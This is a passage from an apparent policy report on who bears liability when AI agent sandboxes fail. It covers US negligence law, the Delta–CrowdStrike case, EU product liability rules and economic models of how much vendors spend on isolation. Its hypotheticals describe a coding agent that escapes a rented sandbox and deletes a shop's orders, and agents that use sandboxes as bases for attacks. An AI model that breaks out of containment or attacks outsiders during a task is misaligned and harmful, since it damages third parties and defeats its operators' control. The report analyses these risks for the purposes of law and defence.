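| Gross negligence | The vendor failed to take even minimal care | Some US courts will not enforce it |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm, whether or not the vendor was careless | In the EU, none against an injured individual |
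| Statutory duty | The vendor broke a law that lets victims sue | Depends on the law |

US judges sometimes test for negligence using a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under it, a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A vendor that refused to spend $300,000 a year to avoid an expected $1 million of damage would fail this test. The claimant would still have to prove that the vendor owed it a duty and that the missing precaution caused the loss.

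Gross negligence is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence. Georgia law defines it as failing to take even the care that an inattentive person with common sense would take. Customers try to prove it because it can defeat a contract's cap on liability. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a company that monitored fire alarms had ignored signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper, and its contract limited what it owed. New York's highest court held that such a limit does not apply to gross negligence. Like the alarm company, a sandbox vendor charges a modest fee to protect something worth far more.

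### The rule against claims for financial loss

The economic loss rule is the biggest obstacle to negligence claims over software. If two companies have a contract, neither can usually sue the other in negligence for financial losses that the contract covers. People without a contract face a similar bar unless the carelessness also injured them or damaged their property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that chartered the ship could not use the ship during repairs. The US Supreme Court rejected the company's claim because the propeller belonged to someone else.

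Courts worry that one mistake could otherwise create almost unlimited liability. Without the rule, every shop that lost an hour's sales in the AWS outage of October 2025 could have sued. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied the rule to nearby businesses that lost customers when residents moved away from a large gas leak.

The exceptions vary from state to state, and several could matter for sandboxes:

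- **Injury or property damage:** the rule doesn't apply if an agent disables hospital equipment and a patient is hurt. Courts disagree over whether deleted data counts as damaged property.
- **A duty that exists without the contract:** fraud and trespass are wrongs between any two parties, so a contract doesn't necessarily replace those claims.
- **A small, predictable group of victims:** in 1985, New Jersey's Supreme Court let an airline sue for lost business after a railway accident forced it to evacuate its terminal.
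- **Personal data:** in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue a hospital group that had failed to protect their records. Georgia's Supreme Court declined to recognise a general duty of this kind in 2019.

The clinic's patients would therefore have a better chance in Pennsylvania than in Georgia. Even in Pennsylvania, they would have a stronger claim against the clinic than against its sandbox vendor, because the clinic collected their records, as the hospital group had collected its employees' records.

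### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs partly in the kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and took five days to recover, while American and United were almost back to normal within three.

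Delta Air Lines' *Complaint* (2024) alleges that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error. It also alleges that CrowdStrike released the update to everyone at once and installed it on Delta's machines although Delta had not enabled automatic updates. Delta put its losses at over $500 million. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Stempel, 2025) reports that this figure is $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, less $50 million saved on fuel.

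CrowdStrike relies on its June 2022 contract with Delta, which caps liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the cap to limit any award to "single-digit millions" of dollars. At $5 million, Delta would recover 1% of its claimed loss, about the same share as the sandbox customer with a $6 million loss and a $60,000 cap. In December 2024, CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the economic loss rule stopped Delta from turning a contract dispute into a negligence claim, NBC Philadelphia reported. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

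On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of a Georgia state court let much of the case continue.

| Delta's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Gross negligence | Continues |
| Computer trespass | Continues |
| Fraud | Continues only in part, over an alleged promise not to add an "unauthorized back door"; the judge dismissed claims about statements made before the June 2022 contract |
| Product liability and deceptive business practices | Delta withdrew both before the ruling |

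The ruling leaves open whether the cap will hold. The judge found Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule unpersuasive, and wrote that two "sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid the rule. But the headline in Transportation Today overstates CrowdStrike's success, because Delta can still try to prove the allegations most likely to threaten the cap. Georgia judges dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it can't succeed, so the decision does not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

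Delta and CrowdStrike were still exchanging evidence in June 2026, according to CrowdStrike (2026). No court appears to have decided since then whether the cap applies. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta in federal court, according to FMG Law.

The incident has already cost CrowdStrike far more than the award its lawyer expects. The note *Commitments and Contingencies* in the company's annual report lists related expenses of $60.1 million and $117.7 million for its last two financial years. With another $18.1 million in the following quarter, the total is about $196 million, net of expected insurance payments. Customers received little of this as compensation. CrowdStrike describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says its insurance will cover the offers in full.

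### If a sandbox vendor skipped its tests

Suppose a sandbox vendor installs an untested update to its isolation software, and another customer's agent then copies the files of the customer with the $60,000 cap. The customer whose files were copied could seek the full $6 million if it proved gross negligence in a state that doesn't enforce liability caps in such cases, and if the economic loss rule didn't block the claim.

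Proof would probably be harder than in Delta's case. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers, so a test on one machine would have revealed the problem. A hole in an isolation boundary usually causes no visible trouble, so a vendor that tested the update on one machine might have learned nothing. Releasing the update to a few machines first wouldn't help much either, unless someone tried to break out of the sandboxes on them.

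The customer would need to show that the vendor skipped a check that almost any competent vendor would have made. For example, the vendor might have released the update without running automated escape tests it already had. The vendor could have a good excuse if it was hurrying to fix a flaw that attackers were already using, since testing would have left its customers exposed for longer.

A trespass claim would rarely succeed against a hosted sandbox service, because the vendor updates machines that it owns or rents. The claim is more plausible when the vendor manages sandboxes inside a customer's own cloud account, as E2B can. If that customer had refused automatic updates and the vendor installed one anyway, the dispute would closely resemble Delta's.

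Removing the cap also doesn't guarantee that customers get paid. If the same flaw harmed all of a small vendor's customers, the vendor would probably go bankrupt before paying most of them.

### The passengers' claim against CrowdStrike

Delta's passengers, unlike Delta, had no contract with CrowdStrike, which puts them in much the same position as third parties harmed by activity in a rented sandbox. Eight of them sued for negligence and public nuisance on behalf of everyone whose flights the outage had disrupted, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) reports that they wanted compensation for costs such as new flights, hotel rooms and missed work.

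The court dismissed the case in June 2025 because, according to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal law overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal without giving reasons. Chiem (2026) reports that the passengers, who also allege stress and physical injuries, then asked the full court to rehear the case. It is unclear whether the court agreed to do so.

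This is only weak evidence about sandboxes, because no similar federal law protects sandbox vendors. The passengers have done better against Delta. In May 2025 a federal judge let them pursue claims that the airline had unlawfully refused full refunds, and in January 2026 a judge revived some claims the court had earlier dismissed (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). As in the Capital One and Snowflake cases, the company people had dealt with directly was easier to pursue in court than its supplier.

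### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It therefore doesn't apply to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. An older product can come under the new rules if its maker substantially changes it, even through a software update, so the rules may soon cover vendors that often rebuild their services.

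The directive treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account when deciding this.

Several other rules would help someone harmed by a flaw in an isolation boundary:

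- The maker can't use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes the injured person.
- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses.
- The maker's liability doesn't shrink because an outsider, such as a hacker, exploited the defect.
- Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable to the injured person.

A maker can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may remove that defence in some cases. A vendor surprised by a flaw in the Linux kernel would find this hard to prove, because if a researcher or an agent found the flaw with existing techniques, someone could have discovered it earlier.

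### Whom the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have claimed for its own losses even if the rules had applied in July.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. If an agent escaped from a sandbox and deleted someone's family photographs, that person could have a claim. The clinic's patients would probably have no claim, because their records leaked but weren't destroyed. A patient who developed a recognised psychological illness as a result might have one.

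Companies have to rely on national law, which varies widely. German negligence law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, while French law has no general bar on claims for them. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

### Does a hosted sandbox count?

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), a guide from a privacy professionals' association, interprets this as including software as a service and AI systems. On that reading, the isolation software and controls behind a hosted sandbox are a product. A vendor could reply that it mainly rents out computing time, which is a service, and the directive doesn't cover services as such.

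The case for coverage is stronger if the sandbox is part of something a consumer uses, such as a personal assistant app whose agent runs code in a rented sandbox. The directive defines a related service as a digital service without which a product can't perform one of its functions, and treats it as a component. The sandbox seems to meet this definition because the app can't run code without it. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the Commission's 2022 proposal already listed providers of related services among the companies that could be liable.

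| How the customer uses the sandbox | Likely category | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| To run part of a consumer app | Component, as a related service | Fairly strong |
| For its own business, through a hosted service | Product, as cloud software | Plausible, but the vendor can argue that it sells a service |
| On its own machines, with the vendor's commercial software | Product | Strong |

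Open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside commercial activity. A vendor that builds such software into a paid sandbox can still be liable for defects in the software. If a volunteer's mistake in an isolation tool injured someone, the injured person would therefore have to claim against the vendor that sold the sandbox.

An open network default is harder to classify than a broken isolation boundary. A default that works as the vendor intended can still be a design defect. The vendor would argue that many customers need internet access and can easily restrict it. A court might find this argument less persuasive if other vendors' sandboxes blocked outbound traffic by default without much inconvenience.

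### Laws that give victims a claim

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, fills part of the gap for the clinic's patients if they live in the EU. Article 82 lets people claim compensation for a leak of their personal data, including for distress. A sandbox vendor that processes the data for a clinic must itself provide security appropriate to the risk. The vendor is liable only if it breaks its own obligations or disregards the clinic's lawful instructions. If the vendor and the clinic are both responsible for the damage, a patient can claim the whole amount from either.

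US law is less helpful. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, lets some victims sue an intruder for their losses. But it rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware and software, which would block the most obvious argument against a sandbox vendor. Victims may also be able to sue under state consumer protection laws, as some of the Snowflake plaintiffs are trying to do.

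### A shop's claim after an agent attacks it

Suppose the payroll software company leaves its coding agent running overnight, and the agent breaks into an American furniture shop's server from a rented sandbox. The agent deletes the shop's orders. The shop pays $300,000 to restore them and loses $1.7 million in sales. The shop has no contract with the payroll company, the model developer or the sandbox vendor.

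The shop has to show that one of the companies did something wrong. It can't sue the agent, which isn't a legal person. It also can't rely directly on the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, because the agent isn't an employee.

| Defendant | Duty to the shop | Causation | Intervening acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll company | It chose to run the agent and set its permissions | Tighter limits or supervision would probably have stopped the attack | Someone may have planted an instruction in text that the agent read |
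| Model developer | It released a model that could carry out such attacks | The shop must link the attack to how the developer trained or released the model | The payroll company chose the task and removed supervision |
| Sandbox vendor | A company usually has no duty to control what its customers do | The payroll company might have opened the network anyway | Both the payroll company and the agent acted after the vendor had supplied the sandbox |

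The economic loss rule applies to all three negligence claims. The shop would argue that the deleted orders were its property, so its loss was not purely financial. If a court rejected that argument, the shop could lose without the court deciding whether anyone had been careless.

The **payroll company** is the easiest target for a claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The payroll company could argue that nobody would have expected a coding agent to attack a furniture shop, but the incidents of 2026 make that argument less convincing.

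The shop could sue the **model developer**, arguing that the model was a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used a chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim that treated the app as a product and let her pursue Google as the alleged maker of one of its components. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling. The economic loss rule would also be an obstacle for the shop, but it was not one in *Garcia* because that case involved a death.

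The claim against the sandbox vendor is the weakest. The shop would have to argue that the vendor itself created the danger, for instance by leaving outbound traffic open by default. An intervening act doesn't necessarily excuse a company that could have foreseen it, so the vendor's defence weakens as attacks from sandboxes become better known. Causation would still be difficult to prove. In the July 2026 intrusion, the agents had other ways to relay their traffic, so blocking one sandbox might have changed little.

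The shop would have a much better case if it had traced the attack and warned the vendor, and the vendor had left the sandbox running. The vendor would then have known about a specific danger and had an easy way to end it. But if the warning arrived after the orders were gone, the vendor's delay would not have caused that loss.

The September 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI cites a California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. The law applies to companies that developed, modified or used the AI, and a vendor that only rented out the computer could plausibly say it did none of these.

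Nobody appears to have filed a public claim for damages against a sandbox vendor over an agent's attack. The lawsuit against OpenAI seeks no damages, so the court won't decide how to divide such a loss.

### What scholars propose

Legal scholars have mostly focused on the companies that build and use AI. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should judge AI systems by objective standards of behaviour, because software has no intentions to examine, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. Under this approach, the furniture shop would have less need to reconstruct why the agent attacked, but it would still need a rule for dividing responsibility among the three companies.

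Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for certain harms from advanced AI. He also wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become catastrophes, because after a catastrophe the developer might be unable to pay, or there might be no functioning court to award damages.

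Bryan Choi is more favourable to ordinary negligence law, which focuses on how carefully the people building AI systems worked. That would protect a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution, but leave the shop to bear its own loss.

Weil's approach could affect sandbox vendors even if victims never sued them. A developer that expected to pay for its agents' attacks would have a strong reason to choose safer sandboxes for its own tests and products, and large developers have enough bargaining power to demand higher liability caps from vendors. A developer would have less influence when an unrelated customer, such as the payroll company, picks the sandbox. It could require certain protections in its terms of use, but it would struggle to check whether thousands of customers had followed them.

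## Whether vendors spend too little on isolation

Contracts and courts usually leave a sandbox vendor with only a small part of the loss when its isolation fails. That gives the vendor a reason to spend too little on preventing failures, though other pressures, such as the fear of losing customers, encourage it to spend more. Vendors don't appear to publish what they spend on isolation, but indirect evidence suggests that cloud companies sometimes skip affordable precautions, especially ones customers can't see.

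### What counts as too little

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls a level of care efficient if it minimises the cost of care plus expected accident losses. A vendor spends too little on isolation if it spends less than the amount that minimises this total, counting everyone's losses and not just its own.

A breach doesn't prove that a vendor spent too little on isolation, because some risk remains even at the efficient level of spending. Suppose 20 vendors each spend the efficient amount and each still has a 0.5% chance of a serious failure per year. The chance that at least one of them fails within ten years is then 63%.

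A clean record doesn't prove much either. A careless vendor with a 5% chance of failure each year has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one, and most specialist vendors have sold sandboxes for only a few years.

### A model of the vendor's choice

A simple model shows how a vendor's share of the loss affects its spending. It uses five quantities:

- **x** is what the vendor spends on isolation each year.
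- **p0** is the chance of a serious failure in a year if the vendor spends nothing.
- **k** measures how quickly spending lowers that chance, which becomes p0·e^(-kx).
- **L** is the loss that a failure causes to everyone.
- **s** is the share of L that the vendor expects to bear, through payments or lost business.

The vendor minimises its own total cost, x + p0·e^(-kx)·s·L. It keeps spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens when k·p0·e^(-kx)·s·L = 1. Solving for x gives

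x = ln(k·p0·s·L) / k

The best amount for everyone counts the whole loss, so it sets s = 1. The vendor's spending therefore falls short by ln(1/s)/k.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a vendor has p0 = 10%, L = $1,000 million and k = 0.2 per $1 million, so the chance of failure halves with every $3.5 million spent. The best spending is ln(20)/0.2, or $15.0 million a year, which leaves a 0.5% chance of failure. A vendor that bears only 10% of the loss spends ln(2)/0.2, or $3.5 million, which leaves a 5% chance.

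| Vendor's share of the loss | Vendor's yearly spending | Yearly chance of failure | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15.0 million | 0.5% | $20.0 million |
| 50% | $11.5 million | 1% | $21.5 million |
| 25% | $8.0 million | 2% | $28.0 million |
| 10% | $3.5 million | 5% | $53.5 million |
| 5% or less | $0 | 10% | $100 million |

Even a vendor that bears only half the loss comes within $1.5 million of the best total. The total gets much worse when the vendor's share is very small, and a cap of twelve months' fees can easily leave a vendor with 1% of a customer's loss. If contracts were its only concern, the vendor in this example would spend nothing on isolation. Real vendors do spend on it, so they probably expect a failure to cost them much more than their contracts require.

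The right amount also depends on the vendor's size, so a budget that is far too low for a large vendor could be right for a small one. If a failure would cost only $100 million, the best budget is $3.5 million, and a 5% chance of failure is acceptable.

If p0 doubled because agents became better at finding flaws, the vendor's spending and the best spending would both rise by $3.5 million, so the gap between them would stay the same. The result is more sensitive to k, which is also very hard to estimate. With k = 0.1, the best spending rises to $23.0 million, while the vendor that bears 10% of the loss spends nothing.

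Security spending alone can also be misleading. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* compares how banks handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the US, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. US banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. This supports the idea that liability changes behaviour, but it means a vendor with a big security budget could still be careless.

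### Customers' own precautions

The model leaves out the customer, who also affects the risk by choosing the agent's credentials and network rules. A customer who expects full compensation for every failure has no financial reason to choose them carefully. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that in a simple two-party model, the fully compensated party's best choice is to make no effort.

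That does no harm in Varian's simplest case, where one party can do all the work more cheaply than the other. It would do harm with sandboxes, because the customer, not the vendor, knows which database table the agent needs.

A negligence rule is one way to avoid this problem. The vendor pays only if its care fell below a set standard, so a customer whose vendor met the standard bears its own loss and still has a reason to be careful. Another is to fine the vendor without giving the money to the customer.

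This objection is a reason to limit how much of a customer's loss the vendor should bear, but it applies much less to third parties. The clinic's patients can't change the sandbox's settings, so compensating them wouldn't make anyone careless.

In early 2000, attackers used large numbers of hijacked computers to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson recounts Varian's explanation that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers, but not even $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon. Varian proposed that the operators of the networks the traffic came from should bear the costs, and they could then pressure their users or supply the protection themselves. When an agent attacks an outsider, the sandbox vendor is in a similar position to those operators, because the vendor can restrict outbound traffic for thousands of customers who have little reason to do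 so.

### Isolation quality is hard to see

A vendor that spends more on isolation can recover the cost only if customers will pay more. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why they may not. In one version of its used-car example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold.

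But buyers can't see the quality of any particular car. If the price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same thing happens at every other price.

Anderson applies this argument to security products. In the sandbox example, a vendor that spends $15.0 million and one that spends $3.5 million would have to charge the same price if customers couldn't tell them apart. The careful vendor would earn $11.5 million less each year, before counting its smaller risk of loss.

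Even specialists find isolation hard to judge. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products on six properties, including how well the isolation software limits contact with the host's kernel and how quickly each product adopts security fixes. The types of isolation differed clearly in architecture, but type alone didn't determine how a product would perform. In the three products that use small virtual machines, code in the sandbox could reach 7, 11 and 12 of 14 system features associated with past attacks, although reaching a feature doesn't mean the code can exploit it. The product with 12 looked worst on this test but best on another, because it made the fewest kinds of system call in routine use. Andronchik and Lokhmakov declined to combine the results into one ranking because customers face different threats.

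They also warn that a lack of published flaws doesn't show that software is safe. One product's isolation software had none, but it also had no public programme of automated testing and no academic study, so they treated its safety as unmeasured.

The most useful finding is that products took anywhere from no time to more than 471 days to adopt newer versions of the isolation software they used. For flaws disclosed in a coordinated way, the makers of that software typically had a fix ready on the day of disclosure. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not tell how quickly E2B's hosted service adopted newer versions. They tested only products on an operator's own machine, so their results are not an assessment of the vendors' clouds, but a customer of a hosted service usually sees even less than they did.

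The Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that the lemons argument assumes sellers know how good their products are, when sellers of security are as ignorant as buyers. This is partly right, since no vendor knows how many undiscovered flaws its isolation has. But a vendor knows which version of Firecracker it runs and how long it takes to install a fix.

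### What vendors compete on

If customers rewarded better isolation, vendors would have good reason to publish isolation tests. But their marketing and the public comparisons focus mostly on other things.

Superagent's *AI Code Sandbox Benchmark 2026* rates seven vendors on developer experience and pricing. *sandbox bench* scores services on how well they let an agent log in, create a sandbox, run code, handle files and delete the sandbox. *Sandbox Provider Comparison (5 Providers)* covers speed, storage, snapshots, images and price. LogRocket's *Comparing AI agent sandbox platforms E2B Modal Daytona and more* does include isolation. Its table lists the type for each of its 15 platforms, whereas the start-up times it gives for E2B and Daytona are measured.

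Vendors also cite price in their own marketing. Novita claims in its *AI Agent Sandbox Evaluation Guide* that its product meets "the same isolation requirements at a lower per-second cost". Şahin, an engineer at Upstash, calls his company's product the best overall for most agents on features and price. Upstash isolates its sandboxes with containers, the lightest kind of isolation.

Buyers can't rely on these comparisons even for the type of isolation each vendor uses. Novita's *Best AI agent sandboxes 2026* lists Daytona as a virtual machine, but LogRocket lists it as a container by default, with stronger isolation as an option. Novita also lists Vercel as a container, although Vercel runs its containers inside a virtual machine.

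The figures for speed also disagree, even though speed should be easier to check. Superagent gives start-up times of about 90 milliseconds for Daytona and 150 for E2B, while LogRocket measured 742 and 717. The two sources may have timed different things, since a customer also waits for the request to travel to the vendor and back.

This suggests that extra spending on isolation attracts few new customers. It doesn't prove that vendors neglect isolation, because a vendor might spend heavily on it and still advertise speed if customers assume that every sandbox isolates properly.

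Anderson argues that in markets where customers get locked in, being early is worth so much that it can be rational to release a product quickly and secure it later. Strict security can also put off the outside developers that a platform needs to attract. The lock-in argument is weaker for sandboxes, because toolkits such as TanStack's make it fairly easy to change vendors. The point about developers fits sandboxes well, since a blocked connection is often the first thing developers notice.

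### When the vendor can't pay

Making a vendor liable for the whole loss would not help much if the vendor couldn't pay. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. If the vendor in the model were liable for all $1,000 million but had only $100 million, it would spend $3.5 million on isolation, as if it bore 10% of the loss. If it had $50 million or less, it would spend nothing.

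A vendor like this also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes enough care is not liable. In the example, if courts required $15.0 million of spending, any vendor with more than about $368 million in assets would find it cheaper to comply than to risk those assets. A vendor with $368 million would spend only about $10.0 million if it were liable for every failure, however careful it was. However, a court would first have to decide how much care was enough, which is difficult when even experts struggle to compare sandboxes.

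Limited assets can also affect which precautions a vendor chooses. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* distinguishes a cap on liability from a proportional reduction. Suppose a vendor could isolate its customers from one another better, so that an escape would cost $200 million instead of $1,000 million. A vendor that pays 10% of any loss would save $80 million per escape. A vendor that is liable for the full loss but owns only $100 million would lose all of it either way, so it would gain nothing from limiting the damage.

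*When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution* finds that firms unable to pay for all the harm they cause may try to make accidents less likely instead of limiting their size, and may even spend too much on doing so. A thinly funded sandbox vendor might therefore work hard on its isolation boundary but do little to limit how many customers one escape could reach. Contractual liability caps don't have quite the same effect, because the vendor owes each affected customer a separate capped amount and so still benefits from limiting how many are affected.

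### Relying on other people's security work

A vendor's best level of spending also depends on what other companies do. Varian compares a computer system to a city's defences. If the wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work and the others rely on that person. The same is true if there are several walls and only the highest matters. But if the city is only as safe as the lowest point of its wall, the least motivated builder determines everyone's safety, and nobody else gains by building higher than that builder does.

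The security of shared isolation software depends on the combined work of its contributors. Amazon maintains Firecracker partly because its own services use it, and E2B benefits without repeating that work. A specialist's low security budget may therefore be sensible if it relies on a larger company. However, Amazon has little reason to consider the benefit to other companies' customers when deciding how much to invest, so the total effort may still be too low. E2B also has to install Amazon's fixes itself, because nobody else can do so for its hosted service.

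How well outsiders are protected from an agent depends largely on the least secure vendor. An agent looking for a base can use whichever vendor leaves its sandboxes most exposed, so a careful vendor's extra spending may only send the agent to another vendor.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) shows that identical firms can get stuck in this situation. Over a wide range of costs and risks, either every firm invests in protection or none does. In an invented example, two sandbox vendors each have a 10% chance a year of letting an agent escape, and each can remove its own risk for $3.8 million a year. Customers can't tell the vendors apart, so one or more escapes in a year, at either vendor, would cost each of them $40 million in lost business.

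Protection costs each vendor $3.8 million. If the other vendor is already protected, protection reduces the chance of an escape from 10% to zero and saves $4.0 million on average, so it is worth buying. If the other vendor is unprotected, protection reduces the chance only from 19% to 10% and saves $3.6 million on average, which is less than it costs. Neither vendor therefore gains by investing first, even though each would pay only $3.8 million if both invested and would lose $7.6 million on average if neither did.

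The problem gets worse as the number of vendors grows. With ten unprotected competitors, protection would save a vendor only $1.4 million. The result depends on customers blaming the whole industry for one vendor's failure. If they blamed only the vendor at fault, each vendor would have its own reason to invest.

### Pressures to spend more

A specialist's strongest incentive to spend on isolation is that isolation is a large part of what it sells. Modal earns $300 million a year from sandboxes. If an escape drove away a third of that business for a year, Modal would lose $100 million in revenue, as much as if it had to bear 10% of the loss in the model. Its lost profit would be smaller, but customers might stay away for more than a year.

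In theory, this pressure could even make a vendor spend too much on isolation, because when customers switch to a competitor, part of the vendor's loss is the competitor's gain rather than a loss to society. In the model, a vendor that expected an escape to destroy $2 billion of its own value would spend $18.4 million, which is more than the best amount.

AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI know far more about agents than ordinary customers do, so they can demand better isolation, and a vendor that improves its standard product for them also protects its smaller customers. But expert buyers don't always inspect what they use closely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used Irregular's test environments, and Anthropic admits that it could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Expert buyers also mainly want to protect themselves, so they may push the vendor to keep their data secret and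 care less about its default settings for outbound traffic.

Audits let a customer rely on someone else's inspection, but it matters who chooses the auditor. Anderson contrasts an older US scheme, in which the government evaluated products it would rely on itself, with later schemes in which the vendor paid a commercial evaluator. Vendors could then look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the later approach and found none satisfactory. That experience is more than two decades old, but AWS's AgentCore also received security certificates while a known way out of its Sandbox mode was open.

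Rewards for reported flaws are harder for a careless vendor to imitate than an advertisement. Vercel offers up to $50,000 for a critical flaw, which costs it little if its isolation is strong but could cost it a lot if its isolation is weak. The offer therefore gives customers some information about quality that they couldn't get by themselves. E2B's standard terms instead limit what customers can learn by banning them from testing its security.

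### Reputation and the 2023 Microsoft intrusion

The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's hosted email is a good test of whether reputation makes a cloud company spend enough on security. Microsoft had ample money and a famous name, but it failed to keep outsiders away from customers' data. The intrusion was not a sandbox escape, however.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read the Microsoft Exchange Online email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board, made up of US officials and private experts, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's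 security culture was inadequate.

The group had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to confirm users' identities. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts too. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key.

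Microsoft also seems to have under-invested by the strict definition. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other large clouds had controls that Microsoft lacked, and that at least one of them already used each of the main practices the Board recommended. Microsoft itself replaced old keys automatically in its business system, but not in its consumer system. The Board did not compare the cost of better precautions with the expected loss, but the missing precautions were clearly feasible and probably affordable.

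Reputation may even have made the problem worse. Microsoft used to replace the consumer keys by hand, but stopped completely in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Customers notice an outage immediately but cannot tell that a key is five years old. Concern for reputation can therefore give a company a reason to favour reliability over security. Sandbox vendors have the same incentive if a security fix might interrupt their service.

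### Who noticed, and who paid for the logs

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alert it had built on a detailed log of access to its mailboxes. Microsoft supplied this log only with a premium licence, which the department had bought. After the department reported the problem, Microsoft investigated and identified 21 other affected organisations.

The department's purchase therefore helped many victims who had not paid for the log. This benefit to people other than the buyer is a positive externality, so customers acting alone will buy too little detection. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers include security logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months by default. Companies often do otherwise. Anderson explains that software costs little to copy, so they earn more by removing features from the basic version and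 charging the customers who need them.

A sandbox vendor that charged extra for network logs would create the same problem. The logs might show that an agent was attacking an outside company, but that company couldn't buy them.

The intrusion did lead to changes. Within weeks, Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, fixed the flaw and moved to safer keys. In November 2023 it announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. By March 2024 it had changed its security leadership and stopped reserving detailed logs for customers who paid extra.

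But public embarrassment wasn't enough to make Microsoft correct its account. In September 2023 it published a blog post explaining how the group had probably obtained the key, and soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation. It corrected the post six months later, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a separate intrusion by a group that the US government has linked to Russian intelligence. The board took this intrusion as a sign that Microsoft had not yet made security enough of a priority.

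It is hard to tell how many customers Microsoft lost. Large organisations can't easily replace their email system, whereas a developer can often switch sandbox vendors much faster.

Customers also can't react to a failure they don't know about. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers don't always publish flaws in their own infrastructure when customers don't need to act. A vendor could therefore fix a serious flaw in its isolation without any effect on its reputation. This avoids alarm, but it also prevents customers from comparing how often different vendors have such problems.

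### Large clouds and young specialists

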